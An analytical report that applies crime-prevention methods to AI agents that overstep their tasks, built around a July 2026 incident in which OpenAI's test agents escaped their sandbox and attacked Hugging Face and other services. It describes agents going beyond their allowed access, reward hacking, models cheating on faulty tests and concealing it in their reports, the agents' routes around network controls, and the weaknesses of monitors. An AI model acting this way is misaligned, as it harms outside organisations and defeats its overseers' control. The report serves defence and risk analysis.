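The reward an agent pursues may be a file, a password or a better score. During the July attack, the coordinator with the large budget hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to hack. Other agents looked for a connection and found none, and the coordinator seemed to lose interest. Defenders who remove valuable targets hope for this effect. But the coordinator's run ended shortly afterwards, and many other runs had ended by then too, so METR's evidence can't show how much the lack of useful results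 contributed.

Developers can deny the reward earlier, while they are training the model. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post with a specified "updated" time on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for this. The agent explored the computer, found that its browser had full administrative rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. If a developer checks how the agent succeeded and withholds the reward, the agent is less likely to learn to repeat the method. OpenAI notes that such methods are hard to judge consistently, because it often wants agents to find unexpected shortcuts.

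Concealment can also backfire. An armoured van without a logo hides the money inside it, and hiding the answers to a test makes cheating less rewarding. But the July agents were uncertain about how the scorer worked, which gave them something else to look for. Keeping a scoring system secret may make information about it more valuable, at least to an agent that thinks its score depends on that information.

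### Provocations

Willison and Siponen compared the 25 techniques with existing computer security and found that some had no counterpart. One was "reduce frustrations and stress", and they left open whether anyone could develop safeguards for it. This technique has some of the strongest evidence for AI agents.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

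This is a correlation, and agents with hard tasks also tend to run longer, which gives them more time to find the board. But the agents' reasoning supports a causal link, since the agent that started the board asked for ideas just after deciding it could not solve its task. The problem may also have extended beyond the 198 tasks. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way.

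Ozer and Nti relate such behaviour to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1938 theory that people who accept a goal but have no legitimate way to reach it may keep the goal and change the means. They also tested more direct pressure. In written dilemmas, each step up a scale from no pressure to a threat of shutdown raised the odds of choosing a shortcut by 40%. On real coding tasks, though, neither repeated failure nor a shutdown threat had an effect that remained significant after statistical correction. Every one of those tasks contained a faulty test, so the experiment can't show how much less the models would have cheated on fair tasks. For now, there is a better case for repairing broken tasks than for removing threats from prompts.

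Cornish and Clarke expected techniques that reduce provocations to be useful mainly in places such as prisons, where people can't easily leave and the same pressures continue for a long time. An agent with an impossible task in a sandbox resembles a prisoner, since it may face the same obstacle for days with no approved way out. Reducing provocations may therefore deserve a higher priority for agents than they gave it for people.

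A developer can't fix every task in advance. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't open. The fault was unintentional, and OpenAI says such faults are hard to avoid in training runs of that size. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database asked other agents to upload it. An approved way to request files, or to report that they were unavailable, would have given both agents a legitimate option.

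However, giving agents a way to report the problem may not be enough. The agents in Ozer and Nti's coding experiment could explain the faulty test in a final report. The three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of episodes but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. Their instructions said that a task was accepted when all the tests passed, so an honest report did not count as success. A developer who wants honest reports should probably accept them as a valid result.

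Other agents can also apply pressure. METR found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One recruiter urged a poisoned agent to take part in an experiment, writing "please honor commit". Cornish and Clarke argue that peer pressure works in human groups because people bring their friends and reputations with them. The July agents had no such history, but an OpenAI researcher suggested that training them to collaborate might explain their willingness. OpenAI now plans more training on how agents should treat messages from unverified channels.

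### Excuses

Rules and notices remove excuses, such as saying there was no sign against parking on a lawn. They mainly affect people who want to think of themselves as law-abiding, whom Cornish and Clarke call "mundane" offenders. "Predatory" offenders, by contrast, have already decided to offend and have few scruples. Mundane offenders tend to commit ambiguous offences, such as fiddling expenses. Much of what agents do wrong is also ambiguous, because a clever shortcut and a forbidden one can look alike.

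After the July incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked systems outside their assigned task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when OpenAI used a public product's system prompt, which tells the model to stay within bounds, and its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. OpenAI's detailed description names the product as Codex. An earlier summary names it as ChatGPT and gives the reduction as more than 100-fold. The matching figures suggest that both describe the same experiment, but it is unclear which product OpenAI tested.

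The result is promising but preliminary. "Could fall" may describe the best case, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of attempts. It also changed the instructions and the harness at the same time. If the new harness gave the model fewer tools or less freedom to use them, part of the improvement came from limiting what the model could do, not from removing an excuse. Testing each change separately would show how much each one contributed.

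The July agents already had a rule to use only the specified flaw, and according to METR their instructions warned that any other approach would fail. The agents discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it. By contrast, Ozer and Nti ended the cheating in their coding tasks by adding a single sentence that gave the specification priority over a faulty test. Their agent could still finish honestly, whereas ExploitGym agents with an impossible task had no way to succeed under the rule, which may be why so many looked for a way around it.

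Instructions can also suggest the wrong idea. Cornish and Clarke warn that a notice saying "shoplifting is stealing" may remind people of the offence it is meant to prevent. A list of forbidden systems could similarly point an agent to those systems. An instruction that names the systems an agent may use, and rules out all others, reveals less about the forbidden ones.

Ozer and Nti searched the models' own words for justifications, such as a claim that nobody would be hurt. In the written dilemmas, answers that chose a shortcut contained justifications at 146 times the rate of answers that rejected it. A model that rejects the shortcut has nothing to justify, so the ratio doesn't show that the justification led to the choice, or that removing it would have changed the outcome.

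### Do the techniques assume a rational offender?

Situational crime prevention developed around the assumption that offenders weigh effort, risk and reward before acting. That assumption may not hold for an AI agent, which doesn't get tired or fear prison and, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out, may not even remember a punishment. If it doesn't hold, techniques based on it may fail.

Cornish and Clarke defended their account as a "good-enough" theory, a simplification that helps people design practical measures. They acknowledged that it explains little about where motives come from.

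The objection is right about fear, but agents do not ignore consequences. The July agents weighed them constantly. They avoided flags that might disqualify them and chose agents with the least to lose for the riskiest experiments. The consequences they cared about were the ones that affected their tasks. A defender who assumes that an agent cares about an audit or a ban, because an employee would, may choose a measure with no effect.

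A stronger reply is that many of the techniques work even if the offender doesn't weigh risks and rewards. If a step requires a password and the agent has no working one, the step fails whether the agent is rational, confused or following a criminal's orders. The rule in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town likewise blocked harmful actions without anyone having to persuade the agents that crime was a bad idea.

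But their agents had no way to attack the rule. OpenAI's agents attacked and got through the package service that was supposed to keep them off the internet. So the reply holds only if the defender has actually removed the requirement and the agent can't find a substitute.

### Which techniques need the agent to respond?

A simple way to sort the techniques is to imagine an agent that ignores every rule, warning and reminder.

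- **Techniques that would still work.** These include narrow permissions, separate environments, blocked connections, cancelled keys, a fixed limit on running time, and secrets kept somewhere else. Monitoring also belongs here if a person or a system can stop the agent without its cooperation.
- **Techniques that would fail.** Notices, priority rules, reminders, threats of an audit and punishments all need the agent to change its behaviour. So does a way to report impossible tasks, because the agent has to choose to use it. A safety lead needs at least one responsive agent.
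- **Techniques that partly depend on the agent.** Repairing an impossible task removes a reason to cheat, but the agent still has to prefer the honest route once it has one. Delay gives defenders time even if the agent is willing to wait, though it prevents nothing unless they use that time.

Which techniques work also depends on who controls the agent. A company attacked by a criminal's agent has to rely mainly on the first group, because the criminal writes the agent's instructions and won't use them to discourage the attack. A developer that runs its own agents can use all three groups. Clear instructions may prevent most of the trouble, as they did in Ozer and Nti's experiment, but the developer can't know in advance which agent will ignore them, so each agent's permissions have to be safe even if it does.

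## How do you work out which step is cheapest to interrupt?

The cheapest step to interrupt is the one where a given amount of money, staff time and lost work removes the most risk. This may not be the step with the cheapest block, because a block removes little risk if an agent can try again hundreds of times, take another route, or finish before anyone reads the alarm. An analyst can check for each of these problems with simple arithmetic. The inputs are usually guesses, but even rough figures can show that one measure is far better than another.

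### One route and one attempt

Take an invented attack with five steps, all of which have to succeed. An agent that reaches the first step has an 80% chance of completing it. The chances for the next four steps are 50%, 20%, 60% and 90%. The chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the five:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.0432, or about 4.3%

Halving the chance of success at any one step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, to about 2.2%. On a single route, a defender can therefore choose the step where this takes the fewest resources, even if that step looks minor.

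The agent's chance of success is easier to halve at some steps than at others. Suppose a measure lowers that chance by ten percentage points at whichever step the defender applies it. At the 90% step, this reduces the overall chance only from 4.3% to 3.8%. At the 20% step, it cuts the overall chance in half. A small improvement helps most where the agent is already least likely to succeed, which is easy to miss because the defence there seems to be working.

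The product leaves out damage done before the attack fails. An agent that fails at the fifth step may already have read private files or passed on a password, so if two measures cost the same, the earlier one is usually better.

### Many attempts

Now suppose that 100 agents try the same attack and that no attempt affects the others. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − 0.0432 = 0.9568, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9568¹⁰⁰, or 98.8%. Halving the chance of success at one step lowers this only to 88.7%. To bring it down to 10%, the defender would have to make each attempt about 41 times less likely to succeed.

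Limiting the number of attempts may be more effective. Cutting attempts from 100 to ten lowers the chance of at least one success to 36%, even if no step gets harder.

These figures assume that agents don't learn from each other. When agents share discoveries, one agent's success at a step can take the whole group past it. The table compares ten agents that work separately with ten that share everything. In the sharing group, each agent gets one try at every step, and the whole group moves on if any agent succeeds.

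| Chance that the attack succeeds | No new defence | Halve the 90% step | Halve the 20% step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate agents | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Ten agents that share discoveries | 89% | 89% | 65% |

It still makes no difference which step's success rate the defender halves when the agents work separately. When they work as a group, halving it at an easy step achieves almost nothing, because one of the ten agents will probably get through anyway, so the defender should concentrate on the hardest step.

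Agents can also use discoveries from runs that have already ended. According to OpenAI, on 19 July 2026 agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage, including a stolen key for signing credentials and the code to use it. The new agents used the key and code to regain administrator access. Deleting what agents leave behind therefore helps prevent later attacks.

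Attempts can also fail together, which helps the defender. Suppose the 20% at the third step is the chance that the target has an unpatched flaw. If the flaw doesn't exist, all 100 attempts fail, so the overall chance of success is at most 20% instead of 98.8%. Halving the chance that the flaw exists halves the overall risk, to at most 10%. So patching a flaw or cancelling a key is often a better defence against repeated attempts than a reviewer who has only some chance of catching each one.

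### Several routes

When a script has several tracks, an analyst can draw it as a graph, with a point for each situation the agent can be in and an arrow for each step between them. The analyst labels each arrow with the cost of blocking that step. A minimum cut is the cheapest set of steps a defender can block to leave no route from the start to the harm.

Suppose an attack can take two routes. Blocking the first costs 3 units, blocking the second costs 4, and blocking a step they share costs 5. Choosing only the option with the lowest cost would leave the second route open. Blocking both routes separately costs 7, so the minimum cut is the shared step. If the shared step cost 8 to block, blocking the routes separately would be cheaper.

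OpenAI's research environment had at least two routes to the internet, one through the package service and the other through a service that fetched web pages. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked access to the package service and greatly reduced connections to the web service. It also initially denied all outgoing network access, which every route to the internet required. Denying all access is thorough, but it also stops some legitimate research that needs web pages. The number on each arrow has to include this lost work, which is often greatest at a choke point because legitimate users pass through it too.

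A minimum cut is reliable only if the graph includes every route. If the analyst has missed a third route that avoids the shared step, blocking that step leaves the third route open. The simple version also assumes that a block always works and that each route is a plain sequence of steps. Where an attacker needs two things at once, such as a password and a code from a phone, taking away either one is enough, so the analyst can count only the effort of removing the easier one.

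### The banks behind spam

The best real study of a choke point is *Click Trajectories* (2011), in which Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what a seller needs after someone clicks on a link in a spam email. Hutchings and Pastrana describe the approach as very similar to crime script analysis. Levchenko's team collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam feeds over three months in 2010, visited the sites, and bought from shops that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software.

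Most anti-spam products at the time tried to block the emails. Levchenko and colleagues compared the later steps by how concentrated each was, how many alternatives the sellers had, and how much it cost them to switch.

| What the seller needs | Concentration | Alternatives | Cost of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web address | One registrar handled almost 40% of the addresses | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
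| A computer to host the shop | 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind over 80% of the spam | Thousands of companies and millions of hacked computers | As little as $30 a month |
| A bank to take card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods | Few banks willing to take risky merchants | Setup fees and a delay of days or weeks |

The choice of target depends on how easily a seller can replace it, as well as on concentration. The 100 hosting addresses were not many to shut down, but a seller could replace them almost at once. A bank was much harder to replace. Four months later, many sellers still used the same banks, and those that had switched had mostly chosen banks already on the researchers' list. Only one new bank had appeared.

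The 95% figure is a share of spam volume, not of sales, so a bank counts for more if its customers send more spam. The bank data came from 76 purchases, all made with Visa cards. The researchers assumed that every site in a sales programme used the same bank, and their own purchases fit that assumption with two exceptions. These limits make the exact percentage uncertain, but they don't remove the large contrast between a $1 web address and a wait of several days for a bank account.

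### What happened when the payments stopped

*Click Trajectories* only predicted that cutting off payments would work. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tested the prediction after trademark owners had begun trying this. An owner would buy something from a suspect shop and complain to the card network. The network would then identify the bank that had received the payment and ask it to act or risk a fine. The researchers placed 429 successful orders with 40 sales programmes over about two years and compared the results with records of the complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller stopped using its account at that bank within 30 days of a complaint.

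They then looked at what happened to the next order after a seller had stopped using an account:

| Next order | No complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | About 10% |
| Went through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful order | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly forced sellers to change banks, but this comparison shows little evidence that complaints put them out of business. The results also differed by product. Among counterfeit software sellers, 38% had no further successful order after a complaint, compared with 18% without one, though the software figure is based on only 16 accounts. Among medicine sellers, the shares were 13% after a complaint and 18% without one.

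Other evidence from the software trade is stronger. One large software company complained about every programme and pursued each new account the programmes opened. One programme told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new way to take payments, and a participant in an underground forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's term for this kind of software). The complaints against medicine sellers were less comprehensive. McCoy and colleagues concluded that scattered account closures raise sellers' costs, but that making sellers give up takes relentless follow-up.

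Even a forced move can be a good result for the defender. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, not counting the time of investigators and bank staff. The seller could lose the money the bank was holding back to cover refunds, which in many cases exceeded $1 million.

Sellers responded by screening out test buyers. Some demanded a photo of the customer's identity card, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of orders now went through. Others disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics, and one software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency's account. Two software programmes stopped selling the complaining company's products, so the company no longer had grounds to complain, and both kept their banks.

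An agent that oversteps during a test may have no customers or bank, but the same three comparisons still apply. The single public dataset that gave OpenAI's agents their 14 working keys may not have been a choke point, because agents had already found exposed keys in May and might have needed only a search to find a replacement. Cancelling the 14 keys once would have taken little effort, but the effect might not have lasted. Searching for exposed keys every day and cancelling them is closer to what the software company did when it pursued every new account.

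### Where will an alarm be worth answering?

Each false alarm from monitoring takes up staff time. The number of false alarms for each harmful action caught depends heavily on how rare harmful actions are at the monitored step. Suppose 1 action in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms and catch 0.9 harmful actions on average.

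Now suppose the defender moves the same detector to a step where 1 action in 100 is harmful. It now raises only about one false alarm for every 0.9 catches. If each false alarm takes 15 minutes to check, the time spent checking them per 0.9 catches falls from 250 hours to 15 minutes. For example, the defender could do better by checking only the actions that send a stored password outside the company, rather than every action that reads a file.

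Axelsson (1999) applied this reasoning to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson's example is a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught all 20 could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Catching only 70% of intrusions would make a modest difference, because false alarms have a much greater effect. Axelsson expected staff who received mostly false alarms to learn to ignore them all. The office's figures are assumptions, but OpenAI's staff face the same problem when they monitor tens of thousands of agents.

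Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent, is an example with real measurements. An AI model called a classifier sorts the agent's actions into safe and risky ones, and approves or blocks them in place of the user. Anthropic built it partly because agents had shown too much initiative. One had uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another had tried to alter a live database.

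In Anthropic's tests, reported by the website gu-log (2026), the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real actions. Adding a second stage reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, a figure based on only 52 examples. If 1 action in 100,000 at a step is harmful, the first stage alone would raise about 8,500 false alarms per 100,000 actions and catch an average of 0.93 harmful ones. Both stages together would raise about 400 false alarms and catch 0.83. Catching 0.1 fewer harmful actions to avoid 8,100 false alarms is probably worthwhile, unless the harm is extreme.

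The system also exempts some routine actions from blocking, such as installing software packages that a project already lists. Exemptions like this prevent many false alarms, but an attacker will look for them. OpenAI's agents, for instance, misused their permission to install packages.

A detector's performance at one step may not carry over to another. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on four kinds of system maintenance, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The test varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto Mode blocked only 27 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (19%) and wrongly blocked 20% of the harmless ones.

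Of the detector's 49 blocks, 27 (55%) were correct. Blocking at random would have done about as well, because 56% of all the actions in the test were harmful. An analyst needs to know both the share of alarms that are real and how far the detector improves on chance.

Defenders also have to decide how to respond to a doubtful alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every alarm is expensive and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. Waiting saves effort if the alarm is false, but it gives a real attacker more time.

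### The cost to legitimate work

Asking a person to approve each risky action requires the company to buy very little, but users have to stop and read each request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in its tests a classifier caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. According to Hyrax, testers blocked 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

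These are a company's results for its own product, and people may be more careful with their own systems than in a test. But the decline over a session suggests that each extra request makes people less attentive to the next. An approval step that interrupts people often may therefore take more of their time and protect less than one they rarely see.

Hyrax also reports that in ordinary use people approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety. Still, people seem to think harder about a plan than about the fiftieth request, so asking for approval at the planning stage may be a better use of their time. Later checks are still needed because an agent can depart from its plan.

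An analyst adds the estimated cost of lost work to a measure's other costs. In the invented attack with 100 independent attempts, suppose that halving the chance that one step succeeds costs $10,000, and that limiting the agents to ten attempts costs $30,000, mostly in unfinished research. Halving the step's chance of success lowers the chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points, at about $1,000 a point. The limit lowers it by 63 points, at about $475 a point, so it is better value. If the limit cost $100,000 in lost research, the first measure would be better value, though it would leave most of the risk in place.

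### Is there time to respond?

An alarm prevents harm only if someone can act on it before the agent takes an irreversible step. Detecting the problem, notifying staff, deciding what to do and stopping the agent must together take less time than the agent needs to reach that step.

After the July intrusion, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds concerning activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an hour can pass before anyone begins to stop the agents.

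The table applies that hour to OpenAI's own timeline. It assumes that a monitor recognises each warning sign immediately, which is generous.

| Warning sign (UTC) | Next harmful step | Time between them | Is an hour enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, 8 July, 00:06 | They run code in another organisation's system, 9 July, 08:30 | 32 hours 24 minutes | Yes |
| Agents share 14 working keys, 10 July, 09:41 | Hugging Face's system leaks internal data, 11 July, 04:38 | 18 hours 57 minutes | Yes |
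| An agent prepares a malicious dataset, 11 July, 03:12 | The same leak, 04:38 | 1 hour 26 minutes | Yes, with 26 minutes left to stop the agent |
| The agent uploads the dataset, 11 July, 04:35 | The same leak, 04:38 | 3 minutes | No |
| Agents prepare a second method, 11 July, 15:31 | They run a command at Hugging Face, 16:07 | 36 minutes | No |
| A security tool raises an alert, 19 July, 12:03 | Agents read secrets from an OpenAI store, 14:43 | 2 hours 40 minutes | Yes, with 1 hour 40 minutes left |

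The targets would probably have helped most on 19 July. Staff would have had to decide by 13:03, but they only began stopping the runs at 17:37. Stopping them also took time, and OpenAI did not fully block new launches of the test until the next day. It is now developing tools to halt every run of a given kind at once, and to end a test automatically if the staff on call don't respond.

Responding within an hour is reasonable for the early steps but too slow for the last ones. Three minutes before a leak, only an automatic block or a limit that is already in place can help. Criminals' agents may leave even less time. At the median pace Unit 42 measured, 1.4 seconds between commands, an agent working without a break would issue about 2,600 commands in an hour.

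How soon an attack can be interrupted also depends on when the monitor starts looking. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. That may be fast enough to find a pattern of bad behaviour, but it is too late to stop an irreversible action the agent took mid-session.

### Do two controls fail together?

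A defender who can't find one reliable block may combine two weaker ones. If each misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks will get past both. But if half of each control's misses have a shared cause, such as a stolen password that disables both, about 5.3% will get past the pair. Adding a third control with the same weakness lowers this only to 5.0%, so the money would be better spent on removing the shared cause.

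OpenAI recommends several independent controls for each security goal, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once. Its own incident shows how controls can depend on each other. The secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used these credentials, but one break-in had given the agents both further access and a possible way to interfere with the monitoring.

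OpenAI now puts high-risk agents behind two separate layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and another around the wider group of computers. It is also adding safeguards so that a service under an agent's control can't change its own network limits. To check whether two controls are independent, an analyst can list the passwords, services and software each relies on and look for items on both lists.

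## Who can interrupt an agent that works through several channels?

Suppose an agent stores stolen files in someone's online account, uses a public website to move data and hires a courier to collect a parcel. The storage company sees a customer uploading files, the website's operator sees another visitor, and the courier sees an ordinary job. Each could stop one step, but none has an obvious reason to. The same problem arises on a smaller scale in the email fraud for which Cisco Talos wrote a crime script, where an email service handles the message and a bank handles the transfer.

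An analyst can add two columns to the script, one for who can see each step and one for who can stop it. The two columns often contain different names. For example, a stranger who finds a leaked password in a public file can't cancel it, while the account's owner can but may not know about the leak. Where the names differ, prevention depends on those who see the step alerting those who can stop it in time.

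The first column should record what a party would see at the time, without knowing about the rest of the attack. Otherwise, hindsight will make almost every step look suspicious.

### The outside services in the July intrusion

OpenAI's agents used several services that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI counted four accounts on four public services. IMDA, a Singapore government agency, includes the infrastructure of one customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power, in that count.

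The table applies the two new columns to the steps that OpenAI describes. Most entries about what an operator could have seen are inferred from how such services work, because few of the operators have published their records.

| Step | Who could have seen it | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Collect leaked credentials | Anyone searching the public pages that held them; the service that accepted them, as a login from a new place | The credentials' owner, or the service that issued them |
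| Run code in a customer's application on Modal | The customer, as submitted code and outgoing connections; Modal, perhaps as unusual traffic | The customer, by restricting access; Modal, by suspending the application |
| Store files in another company's customer account | The account's owner, as unfamiliar files; the company, as valid logins and uploads | Either of them |
| Fetch data through a screenshot service | The operator, as odd and repetitive requests | The operator, by blocking or limiting requests |
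| Pass results through paste services, where anyone can post text | The operator, as frequent automated posts | The operator, by deleting posts |
| Leave commands and stolen files in public datasets | Hugging Face and any visitor | Hugging Face |

**The application on Modal** ran code for CyberGym, a hacking test. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Axios (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026) that anyone on the internet could use the application to run code without logging in. Modal says its platform and the barriers between customers were not breached.

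The application's purpose was to run strangers' code, so the agents' first commands may have looked normal. Later, they used leaked credentials to send requests through it to other companies, and on 12 July they connected its container to Hugging Face's private network. A test of submitted code would rarely need to do either.

Modal offers controls for logins, outgoing connections and monitoring, but its customers decide how to use them. Requiring a login was the obvious precaution, but it might not have been enough because the agents had also shared a CyberGym access key on their message board. A short list of permitted outgoing connections would have limited what the agents could do even after they got in.

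**The storage account** belonged to a customer of a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Agents found the customer's credentials in a public archive of pasted text at 18:14 on 9 July and uploaded their first file 45 minutes later. They used the account until 13 July to store attack files, more credentials and responses from other services. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to the company's own systems, so the company could have detected only logins and uploads on an existing customer's account, not a break-in.

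Agents had the screenshot service open a web page that requested data from elsewhere, then read the data from the picture it returned. Whoever supplied the data would have seen a request from the screenshot service instead of OpenAI. The service's operator could have noticed the strange pages but probably couldn't have known that the data was stolen.

Of the agents' channels, **the public datasets** exposed the most evidence. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, reports in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) that its monitoring found two of the agents' public repositories on Hugging Face during the attack. Its software catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. The agents had uploaded them over about eight and a half hours, starting on the afternoon of 11 July. They included attack tools, stolen files and a cloud credential that was valid for another three to four hours when the agents posted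 it.

The agents encrypted much of the stolen material but left their status messages readable, with plain-language labels for commands. Hugging Face had also sent all the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. HiddenLayer reported the exposed credentials but doesn't say when a person there first recognised an attack. Files copied automatically to a scanning service are useful evidence for investigators, but they can help stop an attack only if someone reads them and knows whom to contact.

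### Why the victim noticed first

Hugging Face cut off the intruders a week before OpenAI recognised them as its own agents. OpenAI had far more information about them, including their instructions and reasoning, but it expected them to be hacking. Hugging Face had no such innocent explanation for an intruder running commands in its production systems.

However, Hugging Face only began to see the attack late. By noze's daily totals, 4,914 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before Hugging Face's systems leaked any internal data. According to HiddenLayer, investigators reconstructed the attack partly from logs recovered from the outside application. Hugging Face's own alarms could not have covered all the preparation on other companies' services.

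### People as a channel

An agent can also act through people. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire workers, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026. Its suggested jobs include inspecting a shopfront and collecting a package.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers what would happen if an agent divided a crime into jobs like these. In one scenario, a user asks an agent for help with a bank robbery. The agent hires people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach the user to pick locks. Each worker may know only about their own job.

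Krook mainly asks who would be legally responsible. Under the English rule on "innocent agents", someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime isn't guilty, and the person who arranged it is held responsible instead. If an AI agent arranged the crime and its user never intended one, there may be nobody to convict.

Krook examines the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the workers in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. The party is clearly liable in one outcome, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and there is no liability in nine. These counts don't measure how often crimes would go unpunished, because five of the nine concern the agent, which current law can't hold liable in any scenario, and one guilty person may be enough for a prosecution.

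The paper's real cases support only parts of the scenario. They include chatbots that encouraged or advised people planning attacks, hackers who directed an AI agent, and an agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Krook also quotes an agent's request for someone to deliver a cold Pepsi to a man in Barcelona. None of these cases involves an agent that divided a crime among workers who didn't know the plan, so that part of the scenario is a prediction.

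*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) identified six types of abuse on the hiring platform RentAHuman, ranging from credential fraud to automated reconnaissance. It examined 303 job posts and traced 32.7% of them, about 99, to software. Some of the software may have been simple programs written by people, so the figure doesn't show that AI agents chose a third of the jobs.

### Does a divided plan leave anyone able to intervene?

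Several people or companies could still intervene, even if no worker knows the whole plan.

- **Hiring.** The agent needs an account on a platform, whose operator can read the job description and close the account.
- **Payment.** As Krook notes, a user has to give the agent card details or a login. RentAHuman holds payments in escrow, which means that the money waits with a third party until its release. A suspicious payment could stay there longer.
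- **Instructions.** The worker has to understand the job well enough to do it, and can ask questions, refuse or report it. A van rental clerk or another person the worker meets may also become suspicious.

The people who could interrupt the agent may not know enough to act. Suppose an agent hires five workers and each has a 5% chance of reporting the job, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the agent divides the same plan among 20 workers, and each job looks innocent enough that each worker's chance of reporting it falls to 1%, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Dividing the plan further makes each job less suspicious but gives more people a chance to notice something.

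A report about one odd errand may also achieve little unless someone can find the others. The hiring platform can find them if they all come from one account. If the agent uses several platforms but pays with one card, the card company may be better able to find them.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* found that seven simple screening rules could catch the most blatant abuse with fewer than 2% false positives. RentAHuman had no such screening at the time of the study, in February 2026. The rules would be an easy first measure, but a request to rent a van would probably pass them. To detect a plan carefully split into separate jobs, a platform would have to compare jobs from the same account and look for combinations that make sense only as part of a crime.

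### Who is best placed to act?

The table compares the main parties that could interrupt an agent. It describes typical positions, and a particular company may see or do more.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do | Incentive to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Instructions and actions, and sometimes reasoning, if it hosts the model | End the session or close the account | Legal and reputational risk, weighed against blocking honest customers |
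| Deploying organisation | The assigned task, permissions and logs | Stop the agent and cancel its access | Strong if it would suffer the harm, weaker if outsiders would, absent if it is a criminal group |
| Cloud host | Logins, traffic and computing use, but often not their purpose | Suspend an application or account | Protecting its service without disrupting paying customers |
| Messaging provider | Senders, volume and timing, plus content if it isn't encrypted | Block or delay messages | Keeping users safe without losing their legitimate messages |
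| Payment firm | Payer, recipient, amount and timing | Delay or refuse a payment, or freeze money | Fraud losses and fines, weighed against lost business |
| Hiring platform | Job descriptions, accounts and payments | Remove a job, hold a payment or warn a worker | Its reputation, weighed against income from jobs |
| Victim | Activity on its own systems | Cut off access and cancel credentials | Usually the strongest |

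The developer and the deploying organisation can see the most because they may be able to follow the agent from one channel to the next. In July, OpenAI was both developer and deployer, and it could have stopped every agent without help from Modal or anyone else. Monitoring at the source is therefore the first thing to invest in when a legitimate organisation runs the agent.

If a criminal runs an open model on a private computer, neither the developer nor an honest deploying organisation can monitor it. The victim then depends more on hosts, payment firms and other companies, which see less of the attack and may not be harmed by it. Outside pressure can change these companies' incentives, as it did when card networks threatened to fine banks that handled payments for spammers.

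For each script, the analyst should look for a party that can see the attack early, recognize it and interrupt it. A screenshot service may see an attack early but not recognize it. A victim knows that something is wrong but may have only minutes to respond. A payment firm can have both a useful view of the attack and the power to delay it, but only if the attack needs a payment.

### What would sharing evidence add?

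Weak signs can become useful when companies combine them. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attack, and four companies each notice something ten times as common in attacks as in ordinary use. Each company alone would put the chance of an attack at about 1 in 10,000, too low to justify suspending a customer. If the four signs come from the same actor and are otherwise unrelated, together they raise the chance to about 1 in 11, high enough for a person to investigate.

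In practice, the signs are often related. A software tester may use a new server, a paste service and automated uploads for one legitimate project, so the combined evidence would be weaker than this calculation implies. The companies also need a way to tell that they are seeing the same actor.

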